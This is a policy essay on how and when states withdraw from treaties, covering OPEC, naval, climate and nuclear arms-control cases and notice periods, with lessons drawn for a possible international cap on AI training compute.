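At the end of November 2023 the group gave Angola a quota of 1.11 million barrels a day for 2024, well below its 2023 quota. Angola had asked for 1.18 million. On 21 December it announced that it was leaving, and its oil minister said that membership no longer served the country's interests. Under OPEC's statute, a notice of withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year, which was also when the new quota began. A member that disliked next year's limit therefore had a month to leave before the limit applied.

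Angola gained very little output by leaving OPEC. Its fields were ageing, and in 2024 it still produced around 1.1 million barrels a day, roughly the quota it had rejected. It seems to have left more because it objected to the lower quota than because it needed to produce above it.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could raise its oil output a great deal by leaving OPEC. *UAE quits OPEC in blow to cartel* (Ziady, Salem and Tamimi, 2026) cites an estimate that its quota was 3.2 million barrels a day and its capacity close to 5 million. The UAE announced its exit on 28 April 2026 and left on 1 May. Its energy ministry cited the national interest and a review of the country's production capacity (Rigzone, *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*). By September the UAE was pumping 3.9 million barrels a day, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That was 470,000 more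 than its quota for May would have allowed, though the state oil company disputes the data.

The UAE did not leave ahead of a cut. It had spent years asking for a higher quota, and the limit became more restrictive as its capacity grew. The date had more to do with the Iran war, which had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed prices up. The energy minister told CNN that leaving then would avoid putting pressure on prices for other producers. A state may time its exit for when the others will mind least, which cannot be predicted from a treaty's schedule.

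The UAE left after three days' notice, which was also much less than the statute's wording allows. Unless the other members agreed to let it go sooner, it should have stayed until January 2027.

Iraq may be the next to leave OPEC. A review meant to help set the 2027 quotas made a preliminary estimate of Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wants a ceiling of 5.9 million. On 30 November 2026, Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash* reported that Iraq was considering leaving but leaning towards suspending its membership, and that the United States had been pressing it to leave. Kazakhstan had also objected to its own assessment. According to UA.News' *Iraq has threatened to withdraw from the OPEC oil cartel*, the group postponed the new quotas and kept existing production levels until at least the end of March 2027.

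Iraq helped to postpone a limit without leaving. A count of withdrawals would not include this, yet in a compute agreement it might well be a more common problem than withdrawal. The cap would not fall on schedule because one important party was ready to leave.

### Japan's two years' notice

Like Canada, Japan timed its exit carefully, but the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty were not about to tighten. The treaty held the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It could end on 31 December 1936 at the earliest, and only if a party gave notice two years before. Japan gave notice two days before that deadline. It wanted a common upper limit for all three navies, and argued that the ratio no longer gave it security.

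If Japan had stayed, its limits would have been about the same in 1937 as in 1936, and looser in one respect, because a long pause in building new battleships was due to end. Japan left as soon as the treaty allowed. Its exit shows that a dissatisfied party may leave on the day a waiting period runs out, but it is little evidence of whether states leave to avoid upcoming reductions.

Between 1934 and 1936, while the treaty was still in force, Japanese designers drew about two dozen versions of what became the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built. This was lawful because the treaty limited ships but did not cover drawings. The Kure naval yard laid down *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended. The ship had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons. Finke expects something similar from AI companies under an agreement with a fixed end date. If they are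 confident that nobody will renew it, they can spend the final period preparing for larger development efforts.

But the long notice also gave the other parties two years to plan, and Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could.

The other powers also had time to negotiate a replacement. Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936, and two months later the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London without it. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches. Because Japan might ignore both limits, the treaty included ways to relax them. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any Washington power had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937, and it did return.

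The other device became known as the escalator clause. If a state outside the treaty built a ship beyond the limits, a party could also exceed them by as much as it thought necessary. It first had to tell the other parties and consult them on how to keep the departure small. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, and Japan would not say. The three governments invoked the clause that spring and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

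The escalator clause kept the agreement in force among the states that still wanted it, which a withdrawal clause alone could not have done. But it depended on knowing what a state outside the treaty was building. The three governments had to guess, and they set the new limit far below *Yamato*'s real size. The ship had by then been under construction for more than seven months, but they still had time to respond because a battleship took about four years to finish.

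A compute agreement could include an escalator clause, which would suit a government that mainly feared falling behind a rival. It would suit the MIRI drafters much less. Building a second battleship restores the balance between rivals, but a second oversized training run would add to the danger if that danger comes from the AI system itself.

### Limits that tightened without losing anyone

These cases are known because a state left. Treaties that tightened on schedule and kept their members, such as the Montreal Protocol and several arms control treaties, are easy to overlook.

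START I required the United States and Russia to come down to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, in three stages that ended in December 2001. Either could have left on six months' notice before any of the stages, and neither did. New START gave them until February 2018 to reach 1,550 deployed warheads, with only three months' notice for withdrawal, and both arrived on time. (START II, which would have cut deeper than START I, never entered into force.)

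Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries with chemical weapons had to destroy them all by April 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Each could have avoided missing the deadline by withdrawing on ninety days' notice, but both chose to stay, miss it publicly, and continue destroying their weapons under inspection.

However, this comparison makes a compute cap look more likely to last than it would be, because states easily accept a tighter limit on something they no longer want. Russia and the United States were retiring old missiles anyway, so the START limits roughly followed their plans, and neither expected to win a war with its chemical stockpile.

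Kyoto offers a closer comparison, because other members were in Canada's position. Thirty-six countries with targets stayed through the first period. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and bought permits to cover the difference. Canada was therefore one of ten countries that overshot, and the only one that left. Buying permits was a less drastic option than leaving, and it was open to Canada too.

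### What a handful of cases can show

Drafters of a compute treaty need to know how often a tighter limit provokes a withdrawal. Finding out would take a list of every scheduled tightening and a count of the exits among them. Cases chosen because a state left can only help show how often a withdrawal comes just before a tighter limit, which is a different question but easy to confuse with the one drafters need answered.

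The rate of early exit depends on which countries are counted. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto gives a rate of under 3% among the 37 countries with a target, but 10% among the ten that were over their limits. The second figure is more relevant to a compute cap, because the main concern is a state that the next reduction would seriously hurt.

A record with no exits would not settle the question either. If each of thirty scheduled reductions carried an independent 10% chance of an exit, all thirty would still pass without one about 4% of the time, so a rate nearly that high would be hard to rule out. A treaty that cut its cap five times, with a 10% chance of losing a major party before each cut, would have a 41% chance of losing at least one.

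Counting exits also misses the states that stayed out because they expected the limits. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it, so it had nothing to withdraw from. The count also excludes threats to withdraw, such as Iraq's.

A rival explanation for several of these exits is a change of government. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol under a Liberal government and left under a Conservative one, and both American exits from the Paris Agreement came under President Trump. Huikuri and Shim cite research which found that democracies are more likely than other states to leave international organizations. On this account, states leave because a new government wants to, and the treaty's calendar affects at most the timing. Sometimes it does not affect even the timing, as when Japan stayed in the International Whaling Commission for more than thirty years after the ban on commercial whaling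 began.

The record establishes that some governments, certainly including Canada and Angola, took timing into account when they read the withdrawal clause. I don't think it proves that falling limits cause states to leave.

### Rules on when a state may leave

If a treaty's dates can affect when states leave, drafters can try to influence that timing through the dates they choose. Huikuri and Shim think exit clauses have their main practical effect on timing. Ignoring the clause has serious drawbacks, so a government that has decided to leave usually follows the timetable. South Africa announced in September 2012 that it would not renew its investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, but it had to wait for the treaty to run out in March 2013. The strictest investment treaties accept notice only during a set window and renew automatically if a state misses it.

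The conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which set standards on matters such as working hours and child labour, have used withdrawal windows for decades. Typically, a state may denounce a convention only during a one-year window that opens every ten years after the convention first came into force. The denunciation takes effect a year after the ILO registers it. The convention on indigenous peoples, for example, came into force on 5 September 1991, so its windows open in September 2001, 2011, 2021 and 2031. A government that decided to leave in 2024 could not denounce the convention until September 2031 and would remain bound by it until September 2032.

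Eight years is long enough for an election or two and for many grievances to fade, but the window opens for every member on the same day. Finke warns that the end of a fixed-term agreement could attract lobbying from anyone who wants to influence whether states renew it. An exit window could attract the same lobbying. This hardly matters for the ILO, because one country's departure does not endanger the rest. In a compute agreement, each major party would watch the others during the window and might give notice for fear of being the last to do so.

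The Paris Agreement sets a minimum period before withdrawal rather than a window for it. A party may not give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year before it can leave. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement had come into force on 4 November 2016, so his government could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, which he lost. Joe Biden began the process of rejoining when he took office, and the United States was out for 107 days.

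Huikuri and Shim conclude that the Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause prevented almost all of the effect of the US withdrawal. That seems right about membership but overstated about conduct. In the 2017 speech announcing the withdrawal, Trump said that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day. Paris lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so a government could remain a party for more than three years while ignoring what it had signed. The delay also worked only because voters changed the government in 2020; if Trump had won, it would merely have postponed the exit.

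On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The UN received the notice a week later, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, with three years of his term remaining. A party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for it. For the returning United States, that period began on 19 February 2021 and had expired in February 2024. The first exit took 41 months from the announcement, and the second took about twelve.

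A bar on early withdrawal protects a treaty's first years, but when a cap falls over time, states are most tempted to leave later. The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest example. Its withdrawal clause barred states from giving notice for three years and then required a year's notice. Because the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, the bar ran out in February 2008, seven weeks into the five-year target period, and Canada could then give notice whenever it chose. A rule against giving notice in the last two years of a target period would have kept Canada in until the period ended.

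## What notice periods achieved: North Korea, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty

A notice period is meant to give the remaining states time to dissuade the departing state or prepare for its exit. The departing state can also use that time to prepare, and it knows its own plans better than they do. Japan's two years' notice helped both sides. Nuclear arms control treaties allow much less time, and four notices under three of those treaties show how each side used it.

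| Notice | Required period | Release | First major step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT, 12 March 1993 | Three months | None, because North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June 1993 | None |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 13 December 2001 | Six months | 13 June 2002 | Work on missile silos in Alaska, 15 June 2002 |
| North Korea, NPT, 10 January 2003 | Three months | 10 April 2003 on the usual reading, 11 January according to North Korea | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 |
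| United States, INF Treaty, 2 February 2019 | Six months | 2 August 2019 | Flight test of a previously banned type of missile, 18 August 2019 |

### North Korea's first notice

North Korea's first notice grew out of a dispute over a small amount of plutonium. The country joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. It then told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation in 1990. The agency's analyses pointed to several operations, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings that North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. They looked like nuclear waste stores, and samples from them might have shown how much plutonium the country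 really had.

North Korea said the buildings were military and refused to let the inspectors in. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, demanded a *special inspection*, a procedure for checking places that routine inspections do not cover. The agency's board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the inspectors of bias.

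The other parties now had until 12 June. The IAEA's board took twenty days to find North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. A week later, according to an IAEA report, Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites. The Council took until 11 May to pass a resolution, which only called on North Korea to comply. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea did not change its position in response to any of these steps.

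Talks between North Korea and the United States began in New York on 2 June, with ten days left. Kenneth Quinones, a State Department official who helped draft the agreement, recalls in *VOA Note 12 Bagel Shop Talks* (2008) that he added a promise, taken from his copy of the UN Charter, that the United States would not use military force against North Korea. In *VOA Note #13* (2008), he writes that the American side returned on 10 June expecting to finish the wording quickly, but North Korea's chief negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, promptly disappointed them.

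The two governments reached agreement the next day. In their *Joint Statement* (1993), they endorsed principles including assurances against the threat or use of force and respect for each other's sovereignty. North Korea also "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" its withdrawal from the treaty. In the *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks with North Korea* (1993), published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, President Clinton called this a "first but vital step".

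A shorter notice period might well have prevented the agreement. Two months' notice would have run out on 12 May, the day after the Council's resolution and three weeks before the talks began. It is less clear that a longer period would have produced a better agreement. The negotiators settled the text the day before the deadline, and might have done the same with a year's notice.

### What the suspension led to

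The suspension did not get the inspectors into the waste stores. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that North Korea let them do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. By December 1993 Blix had reported that such limited work gave no meaningful assurance that the declared plants were being used peacefully. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that the inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made.

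In June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and came back with the outline of a deal. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal a year before his trip, so the 1993 talks deserve more of the credit for stopping it. Bunn and Timerbaev place Carter's intervention in 1993, before the suspension, which would suggest that the American threat of force helped to stop the withdrawal.

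The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, sixteen months after the suspension. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant, eventually dismantle them, and stay in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, and to supply heavy fuel oil until they were ready. It also promised formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the waste stores.

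The freeze lasted until December 2002. One of the reactors it stopped was due for completion in 1995 and, by Fischer's account, could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If North Korea had finished that reactor on schedule and run it at full output, it could have had plutonium for 35 to 70 warheads after seven years.

The 1993 case is therefore good evidence that a notice period gives the other parties time to bargain. But the deadline put at least as much pressure on the United States as on North Korea, which obtained direct talks with Washington and later the promise of two reactors. Critics objected at the time that the United States was rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have done, and that other states would copy North Korea. Fischer adds that none of these critics seemed able to offer a credible alternative.

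The three-month notice period did not settle anything by itself. Most of the bargaining took place after North Korea had suspended its withdrawal. In 1993, *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in Arms Control Today, said that the joint statement had not solved the problem but had given more time to work on it.

### The day left on the clock

The joint statement did not explain what a suspended withdrawal was. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before the notice takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. WISE International reported that Western lawyers thought North Korea was still a member with all its duties, while North Korea claimed it had already left the treaty and had only suspended the effect of leaving so that it could talk to the United States.

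This disagreement mattered little while the freeze held. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied that they had said so. The American-led group supplying the fuel oil suspended deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants.

Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that between 22 and 24 December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment at the reactor, the spent fuel pond and the plutonium plant. By 26 December it was moving fresh fuel into the reactor. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT only after all this, on 10 January 2003.

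*Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), from the state news agency KCNA, declares "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal. In the government's view, this ended the pause it had begun in 1993 and left only one day of the original three-month notice period. By the calendar, 91 of the 92 days between 12 March and 12 June 1993 had passed before the pause, though Bunn and Timerbaev put the number at 89. The statement also said North Korea had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

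If North Korea was right, it left the treaty on 11 January 2003. But Bunn and Timerbaev point out that a state relying on its old notice must also rely on the reasons given in it, and North Korea's 1993 notice complained of a military exercise that was ten years old by 2003. The government's new complaints in 2003 were chiefly that President Bush had included the country in an "axis of evil" and was threatening a pre-emptive attack. To rely on those, it needed to give a new notice, which would have started another three-month notice period.

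Commentators disagreed about when, or whether, North Korea's withdrawal took effect. Kirgis thought it might be valid at once, because Article X is worded as a promise to give notice rather than as a condition of leaving. du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, reported that most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, three months after the new announcement. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, called on North Korea to return to full compliance with the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev read this as implying that North Korea had never left the treaty.

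### Why nobody ruled on it

The United States, Britain and Russia are the NPT's depositaries, which means they keep its official records and receive documents from states that join. They never issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea had left, and neither did the Security Council or the treaty's other members. The IAEA said that it was not a party to the treaty and so could not decide who was, even though its right to inspect depended on whether North Korea was still a party.

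The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* explains why governments preferred to leave open whether North Korea had withdrawn. If it ever returned, it would be better not to have an official withdrawal as a precedent. If governments accepted that it had left lawfully, they would have had to either penalize a state for using a treaty right or do nothing, which would have made it look acceptable to build up a weapons programme and then leave. They would also have had to recognize a new kind of nuclear power, one that had first promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. UN documents kept North Korea on the list of parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

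The silence also created a practical problem. No institution had agreed on when the withdrawal took effect, so none had to respond by a particular date.

### From notice to sanctions

The Security Council had three months to act, from January to April 2003, although North Korea claimed that it had to give only one day's notice. North Korea's ambassador announced the withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN on 10 January, and UN News (2003) reported that the Council expected to hold consultations on his government's letter the following week.

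The IAEA made some use of the notice period. Carlson (2003), in *The crisis in North Korea*, notes that North Korea was still bound by the treaty during those months. The agency's board could therefore find it in further breach on 12 February and refer the case to the Council. For the other parties, a notice period is meant to keep the departing state's conduct open to legal judgement.

The Council did almost nothing with the referral. Officials from the five permanent members consulted for several weeks, and China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement. According to du Preez and Potter, the United States helped put the matter on the agenda before 10 April but did not press for action. The Council was already divided over Iraq, which the United States had invaded in March, and Pakistan, which criticized the NPT and had never joined it, held a temporary seat. On 8 April China stalled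 a statement criticizing North Korea. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the notice ran out, and its president told reporters that the members were concerned.

RFE/RL (2003) quotes a former adviser to President Clinton who had helped write the Agreed Framework. He predicted that the UN Security Council would very probably respond as it had in 1993, with a resolution calling on North Korea to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council passed no such resolution in 2003.

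North Korea had meanwhile restarted its reactor and reportedly begun moving spent fuel towards the plutonium plant. On the usual interpretation, it was still a party to the NPT, so running the reactor without inspectors was a breach. In October 2003 it announced that it had finished extracting plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It had unloaded these rods in 1994, and the Agreed Framework had left them in the country under seal.

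North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed its first sanctions on the country. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) lists nuclear technology, large weapons and luxury goods among the banned supplies. UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test* reported that the Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT.

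The test prompted the sanctions, which came 45 months after the notice of January 2003 and 163 months after the first notice in March 1993. The withdrawal alone had not prompted them.

North Korea's 2003 withdrawal is weak evidence that notice helps the other parties, and only slightly stronger evidence that it helps the departing state. North Korea made its most important preparations in December 2002, when it cut the seals and removed the inspectors. It had not yet given notice and was still openly bound by its inspection agreement, so it wasn't using the notice period as cover.

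A longer notice period would probably not have changed the outcome. Twelve months would have included the first round of the Six-Party Talks, which brought together North and South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States in August 2003. But North Korea would not wait three months and was unlikely to wait twelve. More notice would not have settled the Council members' disagreement about what to do, and the Council did not act in the three and a half years it had before the test.

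The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not say what happens when a state suspends its notice of withdrawal, and North Korea used that gap to claim that it could leave overnight. A compute treaty could require a state that suspends or revokes its notice to serve the full period again if it later decides to leave. Without such a rule, a state could suspend its notice a day before it takes effect, accept concessions, and then leave on one day's notice just before the cap is reduced.

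### The ABM Treaty

Unlike North Korea, the United States waited out the full notice period before leaving the ABM Treaty. The 1972 treaty, as amended in 1974, let the United States and the Soviet Union each protect one area with up to 100 interceptors, missiles that shoot down other missiles. It forbade them to defend their whole territory. The reasoning was that neither side would need to keep adding nuclear missiles if both could be sure that their existing ones would get through.

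George W. Bush became president in 2001 with a plan for a national missile defence. That year his officials tried to persuade Russia to relax the ABM Treaty or join in setting it aside, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. In its diplomatic note, it said that states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

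Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares this with North Korea's exit from the NPT. He finds neither government's reasons persuasive and concludes that having to give reasons did not moderate either of them. He notes, however, that the United States left because its plans would have broken the treaty, whereas North Korea had already broken the NPT when it left.

The ABM Treaty restricted what the parties built, tested and deployed, but not what they planned or designed. The Defense Department could therefore spend the notice period choosing sites, preparing contracts and finishing designs. Contractors had begun clearing land at Fort Greely, an army base in Alaska, in the summer of 2001, before the notice. But the United States could not lawfully build interceptor silos there, because the treaty did not permit a defence of the whole country.

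The ABM Treaty delayed some tests. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several in which radars would have tracked missiles in ways the treaty might have forbidden. The administration was still talking to Russia then, and gave notice of withdrawal two months later.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and work on six silos at Fort Greely began on 15 June. The timing suggests that preparations were complete and only the treaty was delaying construction. But the first interceptor was not installed in its silo until July 2004, 25 months after withdrawal. The notice period let the United States start building quickly, but it did not bring a working defence much closer.

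### What Russia did with the six months

Russia did not try very hard to stop the American withdrawal. President Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He wanted something in return, in particular a binding treaty on nuclear weapons, while Bush would have preferred a less formal understanding.

The two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the notice ran out. Each country agreed to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Bunn and Timerbaev think the agreement was probably one of the concessions the United States made in return for leaving the ABM Treaty. It was a modest concession, because the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed, and allowed withdrawal on three months' notice.

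The six months' notice also gave opponents in the United States time to challenge the withdrawal in court. On 11 June 2002, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued the president, arguing that he could not end a treaty without the consent of Congress. A court dismissed the case in December, six months after the treaty ended.

On 14 June 2002, the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty, which the two countries had signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including Russia's largest, the ten-warhead SS-18. American governments had wanted this ban for years. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several missile silos at once, but an enemy can destroy all ten with a single hit, so in a crisis its owner has a reason to fire first.

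But START II had never entered into force. Bunn and Timerbaev note that the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, had approved it on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. The US Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996 but never the later changes that Russia also required. Until June 2002 Russia was at most obliged not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had signed. It therefore gave up very little by abandoning START II, and it could respond effectively without building anything, by keeping missiles it would otherwise have had to destroy.

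Russia's more ambitious response took much longer. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Russia announced successful tests of both the missile and the drone in October 2025, more than 23 years after the treaty ended.

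Both claims about notice are partly true in this case. The United States prepared during the six months, and Russia bargained. Russia got compensation but never came close to keeping the United States in the treaty.

A longer notice period would have delayed the American defence without obviously improving Russia's position. If the ABM Treaty had required two years' notice, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, the United States would have been released in December 2003, and at the same pace of construction its first interceptor would have been ready in about January 2006. Russia might have used the extra time to ask for inspections or deeper cuts in the Moscow Treaty. It did not need the time for its own security, because its forces could already overwhelm a defence with a few dozen interceptors.

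### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said they believed Russia had hidden the violation by first flying the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flying it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. Each set of tests might have looked lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a forbidden range.

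Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 kilometres. It displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers and journalists in January 2019, but a display could not show the missile's range. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. Its main complaint was that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The United States denied this.

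In December 2018 the American government gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, and its NATO allies agreed that Russia was in breach. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations immediately, arguing that Russia had already broken the treaty. Putin announced the same day that Russia would also suspend its obligations, and told his ministers not to start new talks.

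The suspension largely defeated the purpose of the notice period. The INF Treaty existed until August, but neither of its main parties was observing it.

### Six months without a working treaty

The INF Treaty allowed research on banned types of missile, but not production or flight testing. The US Congress had authorized money for such research in late 2017, more than a year before the notice. The suspension let the Defense Department go further, and in March 2019 it said it would begin making parts for tests of land-based missiles. It acknowledged that this work would have been inconsistent with the treaty before 2 February, and said the work was reversible if Russia came back into compliance.

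The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. On 18 August it launched a version of the Tomahawk from a ground launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Tomahawk had been a naval weapon for decades, and the launcher was closely related to the one in Romania that Russia had complained about, so a test within sixteen days was easier than it would have been with a new design. In December the United States tested a land-based ballistic missile.

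Russia used the same months to pursue new missiles. In February its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered work on a land-based version of a naval cruise missile and on a new hypersonic missile, both to be ready by the end of 2020. If the American accusation was correct, Russia already had the 9M729 in service.

NATO asked Russia to destroy the 9M729 before 2 August, and the two sides met in July without making progress. NATO's defence ministers also discussed possible responses if the treaty ended, including exercises and improvements to air and missile defences. This was a limited response by states that were not parties to the treaty but had the most to fear from the missile.

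The INF case is the strongest evidence that the departing state can use the notice period to prepare. It is weaker evidence against notice periods themselves, because the United States gained most of its extra freedom by suspending its obligations. If it had kept to them until August, the Defense Department would have had to wait another six months to start making parts.

A compute treaty between two main powers would have the same weakness. A state that accused its rival of cheating could give notice, suspend its obligations the same day, and begin a training run above the treaty's limit without waiting for the notice to expire. Drafters could require an independent finding of a breach before a party suspends its obligations, but the accusation might be true, and a state that believed its rival had already begun such a run would find that requirement hard to accept.

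### Russia's position since 2019

After the INF Treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy land-based missiles of the banned ranges in any region where the United States had not deployed similar ones. The United States and NATO gave this little weight because they believed Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin offered to let NATO check that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic Sea, if Russia could inspect the American missile-defence bases in Europe.

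The two sides never agreed on this, and their remaining restraint broke down over the next few years. In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for land-based missiles with formerly banned ranges to the Philippines for exercises, and in July it announced plans to station such missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. By the end of that year Russia had stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus, and in January 2026 it fired another at western Ukraine.

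Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times since August. Ukrainian officials reported that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the United States was correct about the missile's range, and bargaining over whether the missile was legal could not have saved the INF Treaty unless Russia was willing to give up the missile.

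New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. By the time it expired, neither country was bound by the INF Treaty or by Russia's substitute for it.

A longer notice period might have made more difference to the INF Treaty than to the others. Two years' notice would have run until 2 February 2021, thirteen days after Joe Biden became president. He agreed with Russia that winter to extend New START for five years, so he might also have been willing to suspend or revoke the INF notice. Putin's offer of inspections would also have come during the notice period, a little over three months before it ended. Negotiators could then have discussed trading access to the 9M729 for access to the launchers in Romania. But this would have required both governments to keep observing the treaty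 in the meantime, and both had stopped on the day the notice was given.

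## Whether states that leave are made to pay

Once a notice period ends, the consequences for the departing state depend on the governments that remain in the treaty. They may trust it less, and political scientists have measured the resulting loss of cooperation across hundreds of withdrawals. Much less often, the remaining governments have a specific penalty ready. Some of the best evidence about such penalties comes from whaling and from Iran.

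### Fewer treaties afterwards

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) examines withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. The UN's registry contains 2,579 such treaties for those years, and states left them 572 times while other parties remained bound. The main analysis uses only the 222 initial exits, because one exit often leads to others, and states that expect those later exits may change their behaviour in advance.

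The outcome is the number of treaties another state ratifies each year that the departing state already belongs to. Schmidt compares states that were party to the abandoned treaty with similar states that were not, using a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Suppose members joined 2.0 treaties a year with the departing state before it left and 1.7 afterwards, while the rate for non-members fell from 2.0 to 1.9. The effect is −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2 treaties a year. Subtracting the non-members' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general slowdown in treaty-making.

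Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with the departing state in the years after it left. Non-members did not change their behaviour significantly. The conference version of Schmidt's study puts the average drop at 7.9% over seven years, ranging from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% four years after. Ten years after the exit, members were still joining fewer treaties with the departing state than before.

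The effect is modest in absolute terms. An average treaty had about 25 members, which together would have ratified 368 treaties with the departing state over those seven years if it had stayed. After an exit they ratified about 339, which is 29 fewer, or roughly one per member.

Schmidt concludes that states react to broken commitments they have experienced themselves. To test whether withdrawal was only a symptom of relations that were already getting worse, Schmidt treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. In the main analysis, there was no drop before the real exit. A general loss of reputation does not fit well either, because non-members could also see the withdrawal and carried on as before.

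The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. After exits from economic or security treaties, members also cooperated less on other subjects.

France faced such a reaction in 1966, when it withdrew from a NATO agreement on the status of allied troops and told the United States to remove its forces. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked whether that included the dead Americans in France's military cemeteries. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until President de Gaulle died in 1970, but the rate had recovered by 1972. The Soviet ambassador, meanwhile, said his country would gladly sign an alliance with France.

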